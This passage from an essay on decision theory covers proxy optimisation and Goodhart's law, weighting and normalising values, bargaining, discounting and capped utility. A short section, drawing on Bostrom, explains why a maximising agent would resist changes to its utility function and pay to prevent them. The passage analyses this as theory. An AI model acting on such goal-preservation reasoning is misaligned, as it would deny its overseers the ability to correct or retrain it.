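As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider holding every uncounted feature fixed. In Neth's example, an agent that starts with 3 units of each good and is not allowed to change y can raise x to about 3.58. True utility is then 6.58, only 0.06 below the maximum. The remedy is difficult to apply because it requires forbidding changes to features that nobody has listed.

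Their other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each stage, they work out how much utility a little more of each feature would add, relative to the resources it would use. The next proxy counts only the features with the highest and lowest figures, and the machine trades one for the other while everything else stays fixed. If each further increase in a feature adds less utility and uses more resources, the world ends up in the best possible state. Neth objects that someone must measure every feature and know how much it matters, and a person who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

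He puts more hope in what he calls chill optimisation. We maximise the best proxy we have, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy. We need to know only whether life is improving, not by how much or why. Even that can be hard to tell, because damage may appear years after its cause, and a natural disaster could make a good policy look like a failure. If the maximiser is an AI system, it also has to let people switch it off.

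In *All I know is Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong asks how much an agent could do about this problem on its own. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If an agent knows its proxy is wrong but thinks errors in either direction are equally likely, the errors cancel out on average, and the agent maximises the proxy as if it were perfect. But we usually know more than that. For example, a nail factory that maximises its count of straight pieces of metal will make fewer real nails than if it had carried on as usual. An agent that knows maximising its proxy would be worse than some default policy can rule out many of the possible errors. The remaining errors no longer cancel out, so the agent should maximise something else.

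A commenter on the same post doubts that this tells the agent when to stop. Suppose true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x + y can't exceed 20. The world starts with 2 units of x and 10 of y, for a true utility of 22. Raising x to 10 increases true utility to 30, but raising it to 20 uses up all of y and lowers true utility to 20. If x and y already added up to 20 at the start, the agent shouldn't raise x at all, whereas with no limit it should keep raising x indefinitely. An agent that knows only that its proxy leaves something out can't tell which of these situations it is in.

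*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that general-purpose AI systems need a limit on how hard they optimise, because nobody can find the breaking point in advance. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilisers, which choose an action from, say, the top tenth instead of the best one. Any limit chosen without knowing the breaking point will suit some situations better than others. Suppose the agent in Neth's example may raise x by only half a unit. If it starts with 2 units of each good, it gains 0.5 when it could safely have gained 2. If it starts in the best possible state, raising x by half a unit lowers y by about 0.77 units.

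## Changing the weights to stop one value dominating

The linear agent in the kitten example, with weights of 100 for pleasure, 50 for kittens and 25 for mathematics, spends its whole $1,000 on kittens. To prevent this, it might cut the weight of a kitten from 50 to 5. A dollar then buys 5 units of utility from kittens and 10 from pleasure, so the agent spends everything on pleasure. It could buy a mixture of all three goods only if each gave the same utility per dollar, for example with weights of 100, 10 and 200, and even then it would have no reason to prefer a mixture to a single good.

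Reweighting a linear function is therefore a poor way to get variety. It also has a cost in consistency, which a curved function avoids.

### Curved functions and replaced functions

The weights of an agent with diminishing returns also seem to change. Suppose an agent's utility is √pleasure + √kittens, and it has ten pleasures and no kittens. It would give up a pleasure for a kitten. If it swaps five pleasures for twelve kittens, its utility rises from 3.2 to 5.7, and it would now give up a kitten for a pleasure. The trade it wants has reversed, but its utility function is the same. Every swap it accepts raises its utility, so no series of swaps can leave it with no kittens and fewer than ten pleasures.

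An agent that replaces its function has no such protection. Suppose it has ten pleasures and the original linear weights, and a trader approaches:

1. The trader offers 25 kittens for the ten pleasures. This raises the agent's utility from 1,000 to 1,250, so it accepts.
2. The agent notices that cheap kittens are crowding out everything else and cuts their weight from 50 to 5. Its 25 kittens are now worth 125.
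3. The trader offers two pleasures for the 25 kittens. Two pleasures are worth 200, so the agent accepts.

The agent had ten pleasures and now has two. Its old and new utility functions both rank two pleasures below ten, so the agent is worse off by either one.

If the agent could foresee the change, it would turn down the first offer and keep its ten pleasures. That would stop the trader from profiting, but the agent would still miss out on the 25 kittens, which it prefers by its present weights.

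An agent that learns something about kittens may reasonably raise or lower the weight it gives them. But a fall in their price is no evidence about how much a kitten matters.

Some people who think they are changing their weights may not be. Someone who spends a third of her money on each of three goods, whatever they cost, could say she cuts a good's weight whenever it becomes cheap. An agent that maximises the product of the three quantities buys exactly the same things and never changes its utility function. However she describes her choices, they are consistent if a single ranking of outcomes can account for all of them.

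### Why a maximiser would resist the change

An agent that maximises its present utility function has a reason to prevent changes to it, because the agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this goal-content integrity and expects it of advanced artificial agents with almost any final goal.

In the kitten example, the agent's present weights lead it to buy 1,000 kittens, which it values at 50,000. If it cuts the weight of kittens to 5, it will buy 100 pleasures instead, which its present function values at 10,000. It could get that much value from $200 worth of kittens, so it would pay up to $800 to prevent the change. The agent would favour the change if it already had the new function, but it decides using its present one.

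Bostrom describes several exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or because others have preferences about what its goals are. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Finally, it might drop part of its utility function if storing that part would take more resources than it is likely to be worth. This last exception could make collapse worse. The agent that buys only kittens might delete mathematics from its utility function, and then fail to notice if the price of mathematics fell below 50 cents, which would make it the better buy.

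Bostrom adds that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. This suggests a more charitable account of someone who wants to cut the weight of kittens. If the plan to buy only kittens appals her, the linear formula probably never described her preferences well. She can correct the formula without changing what she prefers, and the trader's scheme won't work on her if the corrected formula stays fixed.

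### Harsanyi's theorem with values in place of people

If an agent should keep its weights fixed, it needs some way to choose them. The best-known result about weights comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how a society's preferences should relate to those of its members. We can apply his theorem to one agent by letting its values take the place of people. Each value then ranks lotteries as the agent would if it cared about nothing else. The theorem has three conditions:

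- The ranking by each value satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The agent's overall ranking satisfies them too.
- The overall ranking respects unanimity. If one lottery is at least as good as another by every value, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better by some value, it is better overall.

If all three hold, the agent's overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities that belong to its separate values.

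Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this for two people who share out fruit, and their proof works equally well for pleasure and knowledge. Let each value's utility run from 0 at worst to 1 at best, and write (p, k) for an outcome with utility p by pleasure and k by knowledge. We set the overall utility of (0, 0) at 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

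- Heads gives (p, k) and tails gives (0, 0).
- Heads gives (p, 0) and tails gives (0, k).

Both tosses offer an even chance of p in pleasure and an even chance of k in knowledge. They are therefore equally good by each value and, by unanimity, equally good overall. So the overall utility of (p, k) is the sum of the overall utilities of (p, 0) and (0, k).

By the definition of utility, (p, 0) is exactly as good for pleasure as a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability p and (0, 0) otherwise. Knowledge is at its worst in both cases, so by unanimity the two are equal overall. If w is the overall utility of (1, 0), then (p, 0) has overall utility w × p. Similarly, if v is the overall utility of (0, 1), then (0, k) has overall utility v × k. The overall utility of (p, k) is therefore w × p + v × k.

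This sum is linear in the values' utilities, which need not be linear in quantities. If each value's utility is the square root of the quantity, as it was for the painting collector, and the weights are equal, the agent maximises √pleasure + √kittens. With $1,000 and the usual prices, the agent buys about 9 pleasures and 909 kittens. Harsanyi's theorem gives a sum that is linear in quantities only if each value's utility is risk-neutral in quantities, so that 50 kittens for certain are exactly as good as an even chance of 100 or none.

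The theorem rules out the agent that maximises the expected product of its goods. That agent obeys the axioms but violates unanimity, because it prefers the all-or-nothing toss described earlier even though the two tosses are equally good by each of its values.

Whether this is a fault depends on why we require unanimity. Harsanyi wanted moral evaluation to depend only on individuals, not on separate interests of a state or of impersonal culture. It is less obvious that a single agent should judge outcomes only by how they score on each of its values separately. Someone might think a painting matters much more if there is somebody to enjoy it. She could add "paintings that somebody enjoys" to her list of values, and the theorem would apply to the longer list.

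The theorem doesn't supply the weights. A utility scale has no natural unit, so we could multiply every utility for pleasure by 100 and divide pleasure's weight by 100 without changing the overall ranking. In the proof, w and v are overall utilities, which we can find only if the agent already has overall preferences. An agent that had only its separate values would learn that it needs weights but not what they should be. *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, extends the theorem to agents that can't compare every pair of options, but it replaces the single weighted sum with a set of them, so the agent gets even less guidance.

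### Rescaling to fit the available options

Normalisation rescales each value by a common rule before adding them up. *When Goodharting is optimal* recommends it for an agent that is unsure which of many reward functions is correct. Without it, the agent puts its effort into whichever functions are easiest to score highly on, unless they are very unlikely to be right. Rescaling removes this bias, though Armstrong concedes that every standard method introduces small distortions.

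The simplest method is range normalisation, which rescales each value so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose an agent scores three options on beauty and safety, in that order. X scores (10, 0), Y (4, 5) and V (0, 4). Then a fourth option, W, becomes available and scores (0, −20).

| Option | Scores | Normalised total without W | Normalised total with W |
|---|---|---|---|
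| X | (10, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 |
| Y | (4, 5) | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 |
| V | (0, 4) | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 0 + 0.96 = 0.96 |
| W | (0, −20) | not available | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The agent chooses Y when W is unavailable, but switches to X when W is added. No one would choose W itself, because it is much worse than the other options on safety and no better than any of them on beauty. But adding W widens the range of safety from 5 to 25, so Y's five-point lead over X on safety counts a fifth as much as before.

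A trader can profit from this. The agent owns Y, and the trader announces that W is also on offer. The agent pays a little to exchange Y for X. The trader then withdraws W, and the agent pays a little more to exchange X for Y.

Other statistics don't remove the problem. If we divide each value's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are, Y beats X by 3.3 to 2.4 without W, but X beats Y by 2.4 to 1.5 when W is included.

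Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, call a method narrow if it rescales afresh for each choice. They prove that every narrow method of this statistical kind can lead to circular choices. Range normalisation gives an easy example. When there are only two options, the better one on each value gets 1 and the worse gets 0, so the method amounts to a majority vote among the values, however small the differences are. Suppose three values rank three careers as follows:

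- Pleasure ranks law above music and music above medicine.
- Knowledge ranks music above medicine and medicine above law.
- Friendship ranks medicine above law and law above music.

Two of the three values favour law over music, two favour music over medicine, and two favour medicine over law. An agent that rescales its values for each pair of options would keep paying to switch from one to the next without end.

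Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors prefer broad methods, which set the scale once, using every option the agent might ever face and how likely it was to face each one. The agent has to use the probabilities it had before learning anything about the world. If it updated the scale as it learned, it could choose an option knowing it would then regret the choice. A broad method would already have allowed for W, so adding W to the available options wouldn't change the choice between X and Y.

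Broad methods are hard to use because an agent has to know roughly where an option lies among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors reply that they are describing which choice is correct, not giving people a procedure for making it. That distinction is fair, but an agent that doesn't know its weights still has no practical way to find them.

### Equal influence

Even if the scale is broad, range normalisation also gives too much influence to values that rate nearly every option at one of two extremes. The three philosophers, whose main subject is uncertainty between moral theories, imagine a woman called Sophie who is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent confident in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. On the utilitarian theory, the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony.

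A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying. On the absolutist theory, lying lowers the value from 1 to 0, the full range of the scale, while on the utilitarian theory, saving a few lives changes the value by less than a billionth of that range. Under this method, which was meant to stop one view from dominating, Sophie should therefore tell the truth even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were only one in a hundred million.

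Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors tentatively favour variance normalisation, which rescales each theory's values so that their average squared distance from their mean is the same for every theory. They think this best captures the idea that theories we are equally confident in should have "equal say". They also suggest, more speculatively, that normalisation could help combine goods that have no common scale, as when a government weighs people's wellbeing against damage to the environment.

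Equal influence is easier to justify for theories than for goods. A person uncertain between two theories can weight each by the probability she assigns to it. Goods have no such probabilities. If someone cares far more about her children than about good tea, a rule that gives both the same influence gets her preferences wrong. The result would also depend on how she counted her values, since listing the pleasures of music and food separately would give pleasure twice the influence it would have as a single value.

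### When the universe turns out to be larger

The effect of option W can also occur on a cosmic scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides her confidence between moral views on which value is bounded and views on which it isn't. On every view, she assigns extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought.

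For an unbounded view, the best feasible future then becomes over a billion times better than before. Its value must still be 1, so the value of a civilisation of any fixed size, such as one that fills our solar system, falls to less than a billionth of what it was. On a bounded view already near its limit, the civilisation's value hardly changes. News about distant galaxies would therefore make the unbounded view almost irrelevant to choices about our own solar system, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call absurd.

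Someone worried about a value that grows with resources might welcome this effect. The agent whose utility was x + 100 × ln(1 + y) bought 99 units of y however rich it became. If it instead divides each value by the most it could get from spending its whole budget on that value, it maximises x/B + ln(1 + y)/ln(1 + B), where B is the budget. It then spends 14 per cent of $1,000 on y, 7 per cent of $1 million and nearly 4 per cent of $1 trillion, so y keeps a substantial share. But the rate at which the agent exchanges x for y now depends on its wealth. Becoming richer can therefore reverse its ranking of two outcomes, even if neither involves the extra money.

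Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much depends on the method with three utilitarian views, each with a probability of one third. One view is unbounded, one has an upper and a lower bound, and one has only an upper bound. All three give the best feasible future a value of 1 and extinction 0. The other values are:

| Outcome | Unbounded view | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
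| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A cautious plan has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. If the dystopia is the worst feasible future, the cautious plan has an average value of 0.53 and the ambitious plan has an average value of −333, which is far worse than extinction.

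The pairwise method scales two views to match on something they agree about. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper bound both count bads linearly, so we can assume they agree on how bad the worst future is. To give that future the same value on both views, we multiply every value on the unbounded view by 10,000. The two bounded views can keep their scales, because they agree about the difference between extinction and the best future. The cautious plan is now worth about 167 on average and the ambitious one about 1,667. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that variance normalisation makes the plans almost equally attractive, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

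They avoid strong conclusions but think that, on the most plausible methods, the difference between extinction and the best future counts for more on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. This counts against the hope that a fair method of comparison will restrain a scalable value. The extinction-to-best method does restrain it here, but they reject that method because it responds absurdly to news about the size of the universe.

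### Bargaining among values

Bargaining theory offers a way to avoid choosing a scale. John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the option that maximises the product of their gains, each measured from what they would get without an agreement. If we multiply one person's utilities by 100, every product becomes 100 times larger and the ranking stays the same, so we don't need to normalise the utilities.

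If the fallback is (0, 0), the products of the scores for X, Y and V are 0, 20 and 0, so the agent chooses Y. Adding W doesn't change this if the fallback stays at (0, 0). But it is unclear what the fallback should be when the parties are one agent's values. If the fallback is the worst available score on each value, adding W moves it to (0, −20). X then gains 10 on beauty and 20 on safety, for a product of 200, while Y gains 4 and 25, for a product of 100, so the agent chooses X again.

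According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a normalisation that respects unanimity can be independent of irrelevant alternatives only if one party dictates the result. Nash's solution lacks this independence because the fallback helps determine the result even when nobody would choose it.

When outcomes are certain, Nash's product is often equivalent to a familiar utility function. If each value's utility is the quantity of its good, and each value gets nothing if bargaining fails, the agent maximises the product of the quantities and spends an equal share of its budget on each good. Values with more bargaining power can be given larger exponents. In these cases, the agent doesn't need to change its utility function and violates no axiom.

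The difference appears with gambles. Suppose one prize is worth 1 to the first value and 0 to the second, and another prize is worth the reverse. Under what Scott Garrabrant calls geometric rationality, an agent calculates the expected utility for each value and then takes the geometric mean. With two equally weighted values, this is the square root of the product of their expected utilities. Either prize for certain gives √(1 × 0) = 0. A coin flip between them gives each value an expected utility of 0.5, so the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The agent therefore prefers the coin flip to either prize.

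With a chance q of the first prize and 1 − q of the second, the product of the two averages is q × (1 − q), which is largest when q is a half. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* attributes the preference for randomising to multiplying these averages.

The preference violates independence. The agent is indifferent between the two prizes, so independence implies that replacing one with the other on one side of a coin should make no difference. But if both sides give the first prize, the product is 0, and replacing it on one side with the second prize raises the product to 0.25.

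If the agent had multiplied first and averaged afterwards, it would have obeyed the independence axiom. Each prize has a product of 0, so the expected product of the coin flip is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0, no better than either prize. But that agent violates unanimity, as we saw with Harsanyi's theorem. Under Harsanyi's conditions, only a weighted sum satisfies both independence and unanimity.

*Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* defends giving up independence with the story of a married couple. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job in California. He would like California much more than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't.

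Suppose (Alice's utility, Bob's utility) is (4, 1) for Atlanta, (2, 4) for Boston and (2, 10) for California. The product of their utilities is 4 for Atlanta and 8 for Boston, so the couple prefers Boston. If they have an 80% chance of going to California and otherwise go to Atlanta, Alice expects 2.4 and Bob 8.2, for a product of 19.7. If they otherwise go to Boston, they expect 2.0 and 8.8, for a product of 17.6, so adding the same chance of California to both cities reverses the couple's ranking.

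Garrabrant sees this as fairness, not as an error. Bob already does well in the likelier case, so it is reasonable for Alice to do well in the less likely one. Once the job has fallen through, the couple still don't want to switch to Boston, so a trader can't get them to pay for the switch. They keep to the agreement because they still care about what would have happened if Bob had got the job. Garrabrant thinks one person can treat her different preferences in the same way.

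*On The Independence Axiom* likewise argues that agents can give up independence without becoming irrational or exploitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proof by Peter Hammond (1988) that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility must be either inconsistent over time or non-consequentialist. Alice and Bob are non-consequentialist, since their choice between Atlanta and Boston depends on a job that Bob can no longer get. This protects them from the trader only if they keep to plans they have already made, or would have made had they thought ahead.

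The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar objection to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. It is persuasive when the parties are people, because Bob and Alice each have a life that can go badly, and each could complain of never having had a chance. It is much less clear that anyone could complain if a coin toss favours kittens over pleasure. Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors mention a parallel objection to giving moral theories equal say, that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory.

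The coin flip also does little to produce variety, because it always leaves the agent with only one good. Suppose an agent can spend its whole budget on pleasure, for utilities of (1, 0), or on kittens, for (0, 1), or divide it equally, for (0.5, 0.5). The equal division has a product of 0.25, the same as the coin flip, so Garrabrant's rule makes the agent indifferent between the two. If each value's utility is instead the square root of its share of the budget, the equal division gives about 0.71 on each value and a product of 0.5, so the agent prefers it to the coin flip.

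## Discounting or capping a value to stop it dominating

An agent can also leave a value's weight alone but count a good for less the longer it has to wait for it, cap how much the good can ever add, or ignore the good when the chance of getting it is tiny. The usual aim is to stop the far future, or a remote chance of something enormous, from deciding every choice.

### One rate for everything

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked under what conditions an agent that discounts the future will stick to its plans. In his model, the agent multiplies the utility at each date by a factor that depends on how far away the date is, and chooses the plan with the highest total. Later, when the dates are closer, it chooses again.

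Strotz proved that the agent is sure to keep to its earlier plan only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion in every period. If the weight shrinks by 10% a year, next year has a weight of 0.9 and the year after has 0.81, a ratio of ten to nine. When next year arrives, the weights are 1 and 0.9, which is the same ratio, so the agent has no reason to change how it divides its spending between the two years.

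Now suppose the agent gives a weight of 1 to goods it gets the same day, 0.5 to goods one day away and 0.45 to goods two days away. It can have 10 units of some good tomorrow or 12 the day after. Today these are worth 5 and 5.4, so it prefers the 12. Tomorrow they will be worth 10 and 6, so it will prefer the 10. A trader could charge it a little today to swap the 10 units for the 12, and a little more tomorrow to swap them back.

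Strotz suspected that most people start out with discount weights like these, which is why they often postpone their resolutions. He thought an agent could cope either by binding itself in advance, as people do when they join a savings scheme that pays low interest, or by considering only plans it expects to carry out.

A single constant rate avoids the problem, but it does little to protect variety. It multiplies every good at a given date by the same factor, so if kittens give the most utility per dollar today, they still do at every later date. It restrains only a value that would dominate because it lasts a long time. For example, at a factor of 0.9 a year, a good that adds 1 unit of utility every year for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units in total. But if the yearly amount grows by more than about 11 per cent a year, each year contributes more than the last even after discounting,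 so the total grows without limit.

### A separate rate for each value

To restrain one value in particular, the agent has to discount it faster than the others. Suppose it uses a discount factor of 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, and a unit of either is worth 1 when it arrives. At date 0, the agent compares 3 units of A with 2 units of B, both due at date 5. A's units are worth 3 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.09, and B's are worth 2 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.18, so it prefers B. At date 5, neither is discounted, so it prefers A.

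With these numbers, the agent prefers B when the goods are at least one period away and A when they are available now. If it faces the same choice repeatedly, it will always plan to take B but always take A, so discounting A faster keeps A from dominating the agent's plans but not its actions.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show how general the problem is. They imagine a household of two people, Constantine and Patience, who have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and add up their utilities. Offered 10 units each today or 15 each tomorrow, the household compares 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and takes the 10 today. If both dates are a day later, it compares 13 with 13.35 and prefers to wait. Constantine's preferences count for less at later dates, so the household is more patient about distant choices than about near ones.

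Jackson and Yariv prove that if people discount at different rates, any way of combining their utilities that respects unanimity must either be inconsistent over time or follow one person's preferences alone. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the published version, adds that non-dictatorial voting leads to intransitive decisions. Jackson and Yariv suggest that their result also covers the different motives within one person. If so, an agent that discounts each of its values at a separate rate can be consistent over time only by letting one value decide everything.

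Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this conclusion depends on Jackson and Yariv's assumption that the household applies the same weights afresh at every date. The household could instead measure time from a fixed date, just as someone might value champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, not because of how far away the day is. Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum of utilities with different discount factors stays consistent over time exactly when the relative weights change as if each utility's weight shrank by its own discount factor every period. In the example above, the agent at date 5 would still value A at 0.09 and B at 1.18, so it would take B as planned.

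But the value discounted more slowly then comes to dominate. If two values start with equal weights and have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 per period, the ratio of their weights after 50 periods is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117 to 1. Suppose the agent in the kitten example applies 0.9 to kittens and 0.99 to pleasure, and gets a new budget each period that it can't save. At date 0, a dollar spent on kittens yields five times as much utility as one spent on pleasure. The agent buys only kittens until date 16 and only pleasure from date 17 onwards, so discounting changes which good gets the whole budget but doesn't make the agent split it.

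Millner and Heal's best defence of the fixed clock is a story about twins. Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient, inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday. A planner with a fixed clock can give each of them a share to spend as they please. If Ada has spent most of hers after ten years, the planner has no reason to step in. A planner who restarted the clock might want to give her some of Bertha's money.

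An agent can treat its values similarly. Suppose it has a fund that earns no interest, and its utility from each of two values is the logarithm of what it spends on that value, with discount factors of 0.9 per period for the first and 0.99 for the second. Spending on the first value starts equal to spending on the second and shrinks by a tenth each period. The first value gets about 9 per cent of the fund overall, more than half of that in the first seven periods. This seems reasonable for a value such as watching one's children grow up, which is only possible for a limited time. It is a strange way to treat beauty or knowledge, which matter just as much after the agent has had them for some years.

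### A ceiling on what a value can add

A cap is most useful against gambles. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ units of some good, such as happy lives. The expected number is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit. An agent whose utility is linear in lives would therefore give up any finite number of lives to play, although its chance of winning more than 1,000 is only 1 in 512.

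In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for an agent's wallet and promises to use magical powers to do an astronomical amount of good in return. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that he is telling the truth. If its utility is linear in the amount of good done, it should hand over the wallet if he promises more than 10²⁰ times the wallet's value. If it trusts him less, he can promise more, so he gets the wallet unless the probability the agent assigns to his promises shrinks as fast as they grow.

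Suppose the agent's utility is n/(n + 100), where n is the total amount of good, so utility can never reach 1. If nothing else exists, the St Petersburg game has an expected utility of about 0.06, the same as 6.6 units for certain. An agent that has 100 units, one of which is its wallet, will refuse the mugger if it thinks the chance he is honest is below 1 in 200, however much he promises.

Kosonen points out in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that a very high cap can still lead to choices that seem fanatical. If we replace the 100 in the formula with a trillion, the agent will hand over its wallet for a chance of about one in a trillion.

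Capping only the dominant value also lets the next one dominate. Suppose the agent in the kitten example caps the utility of k kittens at 50,000 by setting it to 50,000 × k/(k + 1,000), and leaves the utility of pleasure unchanged. With $1 million, it buys 1,236 kittens and spends the other $998,764 on pleasure.

### Why distant facts come to matter

If total value is capped, what an agent should do can depend on things it can't affect. Suppose an agent has utility n/(n + 100), where n is the total number of units that exist, and can either add 100 units for certain or take a 60 per cent chance of adding 400. If no units exist yet, the certain option gives an expected utility of 100/200 = 0.50 and the gamble gives 0.6 × 400/500 = 0.48, so the agent takes the certain 100. If 10,000 units already exist in a distant galaxy, the certain option gives 0.99020 and the gamble gives 0.99033, so the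 agent takes the gamble.

As with bounded moral views in a large universe, the distant good makes the agent's utility almost linear in the good it can add. This also weakens its protection against the mugger. Once the agent with 100 units learns of 10,000 more elsewhere, the smallest chance for which it will pay the mugger falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 10,000.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find this dependence hard to believe. They argue that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would not be trivial just because many good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago. They also describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the evidence of their happy past was forged. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive, while another would benefit only a few people, and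 only if the past was horrible. Under a cap, the second policy may be better, because if the past was good, the world is already so close to the limit that further benefits hardly count.

A cap can also make an agent oddly cautious at ordinary odds. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life bring someone extremely close to the cap, and a fair coin gives her those years on heads or an hour of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas observe that she might refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if doing so added one second of misery on tails.

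The best defence of capping is that it keeps the agent consistent. A bounded utility function satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but an unbounded one violates them if they cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes. For example, an agent that prefers the St Petersburg game to every finite prize also prefers any chance of playing it, however small, to any certain finite prize, which violates the continuity axiom. Kosonen notes that standard axiomatic treatments of expected utility typically require utility to be bounded.

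She also describes how a trader could exploit an agent without one. Suppose the agent owns a version of the game that always pays one unit more than the original. Once the agent sees what it has won, it can pay $100 to swap its winnings for a new play of the original game. It will do so because it values any finite prize less than the game. The trader therefore offers beforehand to cancel the later offer for $50. The agent pays, although it could have kept its game for free by refusing both offers.

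The agent could also save the $50 by resolving to refuse the exchange. But it would then have to turn down a game that it values more than any finite prize, whereas an agent with gaps in its preferences could keep such a resolution without giving up anything it preferred.

An agent can keep its choices from depending on distant galaxies by capping only the difference it makes, but those choices may then violate stochastic dominance, as we saw with bounded moral views.

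### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another fix changes how the agent treats the probabilities of outcomes and leaves their values unchanged. In a 1714 letter, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. In the simplest version, the agent assumes that no outcome with a probability below some threshold will happen, then maximises expected utility as usual.

An agent that ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 disregards every St Petersburg prize that requires ten or more tosses, so it values the game at about 9 units. Lowering the threshold to 1 in a million raises this only to 19. According to a summary of Kosonen's paper on tiny probabilities and the far future, ignoring small probabilities also protects an agent from Pascal's mugging.

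The rule violates the independence axiom. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the agent is indifferent between a 0.0008 chance of some great good and no chance of it. Two gambles on a fair coin both give the good for certain on tails, but on heads one gives the 0.0008 chance and the other gives no chance. The overall chances of getting the good are 0.5004 and 0.5. Both are above the threshold, so the agent prefers the first gamble. Independence requires it to be indifferent, because the gambles differ only in what they give on heads, and the agent is indifferent between those two options.

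The rule also violates continuity. If the good is a million times as valuable as some sure thing, a 1 in 1,000 chance of it is worth a thousand times as much as the sure thing, but any smaller chance is worth nothing, so no chance of the good is worth exactly as much as the sure thing.

It is also unclear which probabilities the agent should compare with the threshold. Suppose it draws one of 10,000 raffle tickets, each for a different painting. If the threshold is above 1 in 10,000, the agent would have to ignore every outcome, even though it is certain to win a painting. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten happy years. Described this way, the probability is far above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely.

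The same difficulty arises over time. An agent that treats each day's risk separately might accept a 1 in 2,000 risk of death every day for a biscuit. It would refuse if it considered the whole plan at once, because after 2,000 days it would have a 63 per cent chance of being dead.

Beckstead and Thomas repair part of this with a rule called tail discounting. The agent ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores both extremes, except to break ties. If the threshold is 1 per cent, it ignores the worst 1 per cent and the best 1 per cent. Splitting an outcome into many similar ones no longer changes anything, because they all stay at the same place in the ranking. In the raffle, the agent ignores only the 100 best and 100 worst paintings.

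But an agent that uses this rule is extremely sensitive to probabilities near the threshold. A chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating a single good life. The threshold also doesn't exclude every gamble that people object to. If it is 0.00001, the agent still prefers a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize to any sure thing.

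An advantage of tail discounting is that it doesn't change ordinary choices. An agent that uses it would accept the extra second of misery in the coin toss, because neither side of a fair coin is unlikely. Tail discounting also doesn't require the billionth life saved to matter less than the first. People do ignore small chances all the time, but often because investigating them would take more effort than it is worth, and an ordinary maximiser could ignore them for the same reason.

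Kosonen discusses two similar but less arbitrary rules. Under one, the agent ignores anything it knows won't happen, so it can dismiss the mugger if it knows he is lying. This rule depends on what the agent knows instead of on a threshold, but it is hard to say whether someone knows that a lottery ticket will lose.

The other related approach requires an agent to avoid only stochastically dominated options. If the agent is uncertain enough about how much good there is elsewhere, the option with the higher expected utility often dominates, so the agent has to take it. An option is less likely to dominate when its higher expected utility comes from a tiny chance of something enormous, so the agent is often allowed to refuse such gambles. But this approach makes the right choice depend on what the agent believes about distant places.

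### Timid, reckless or intransitive

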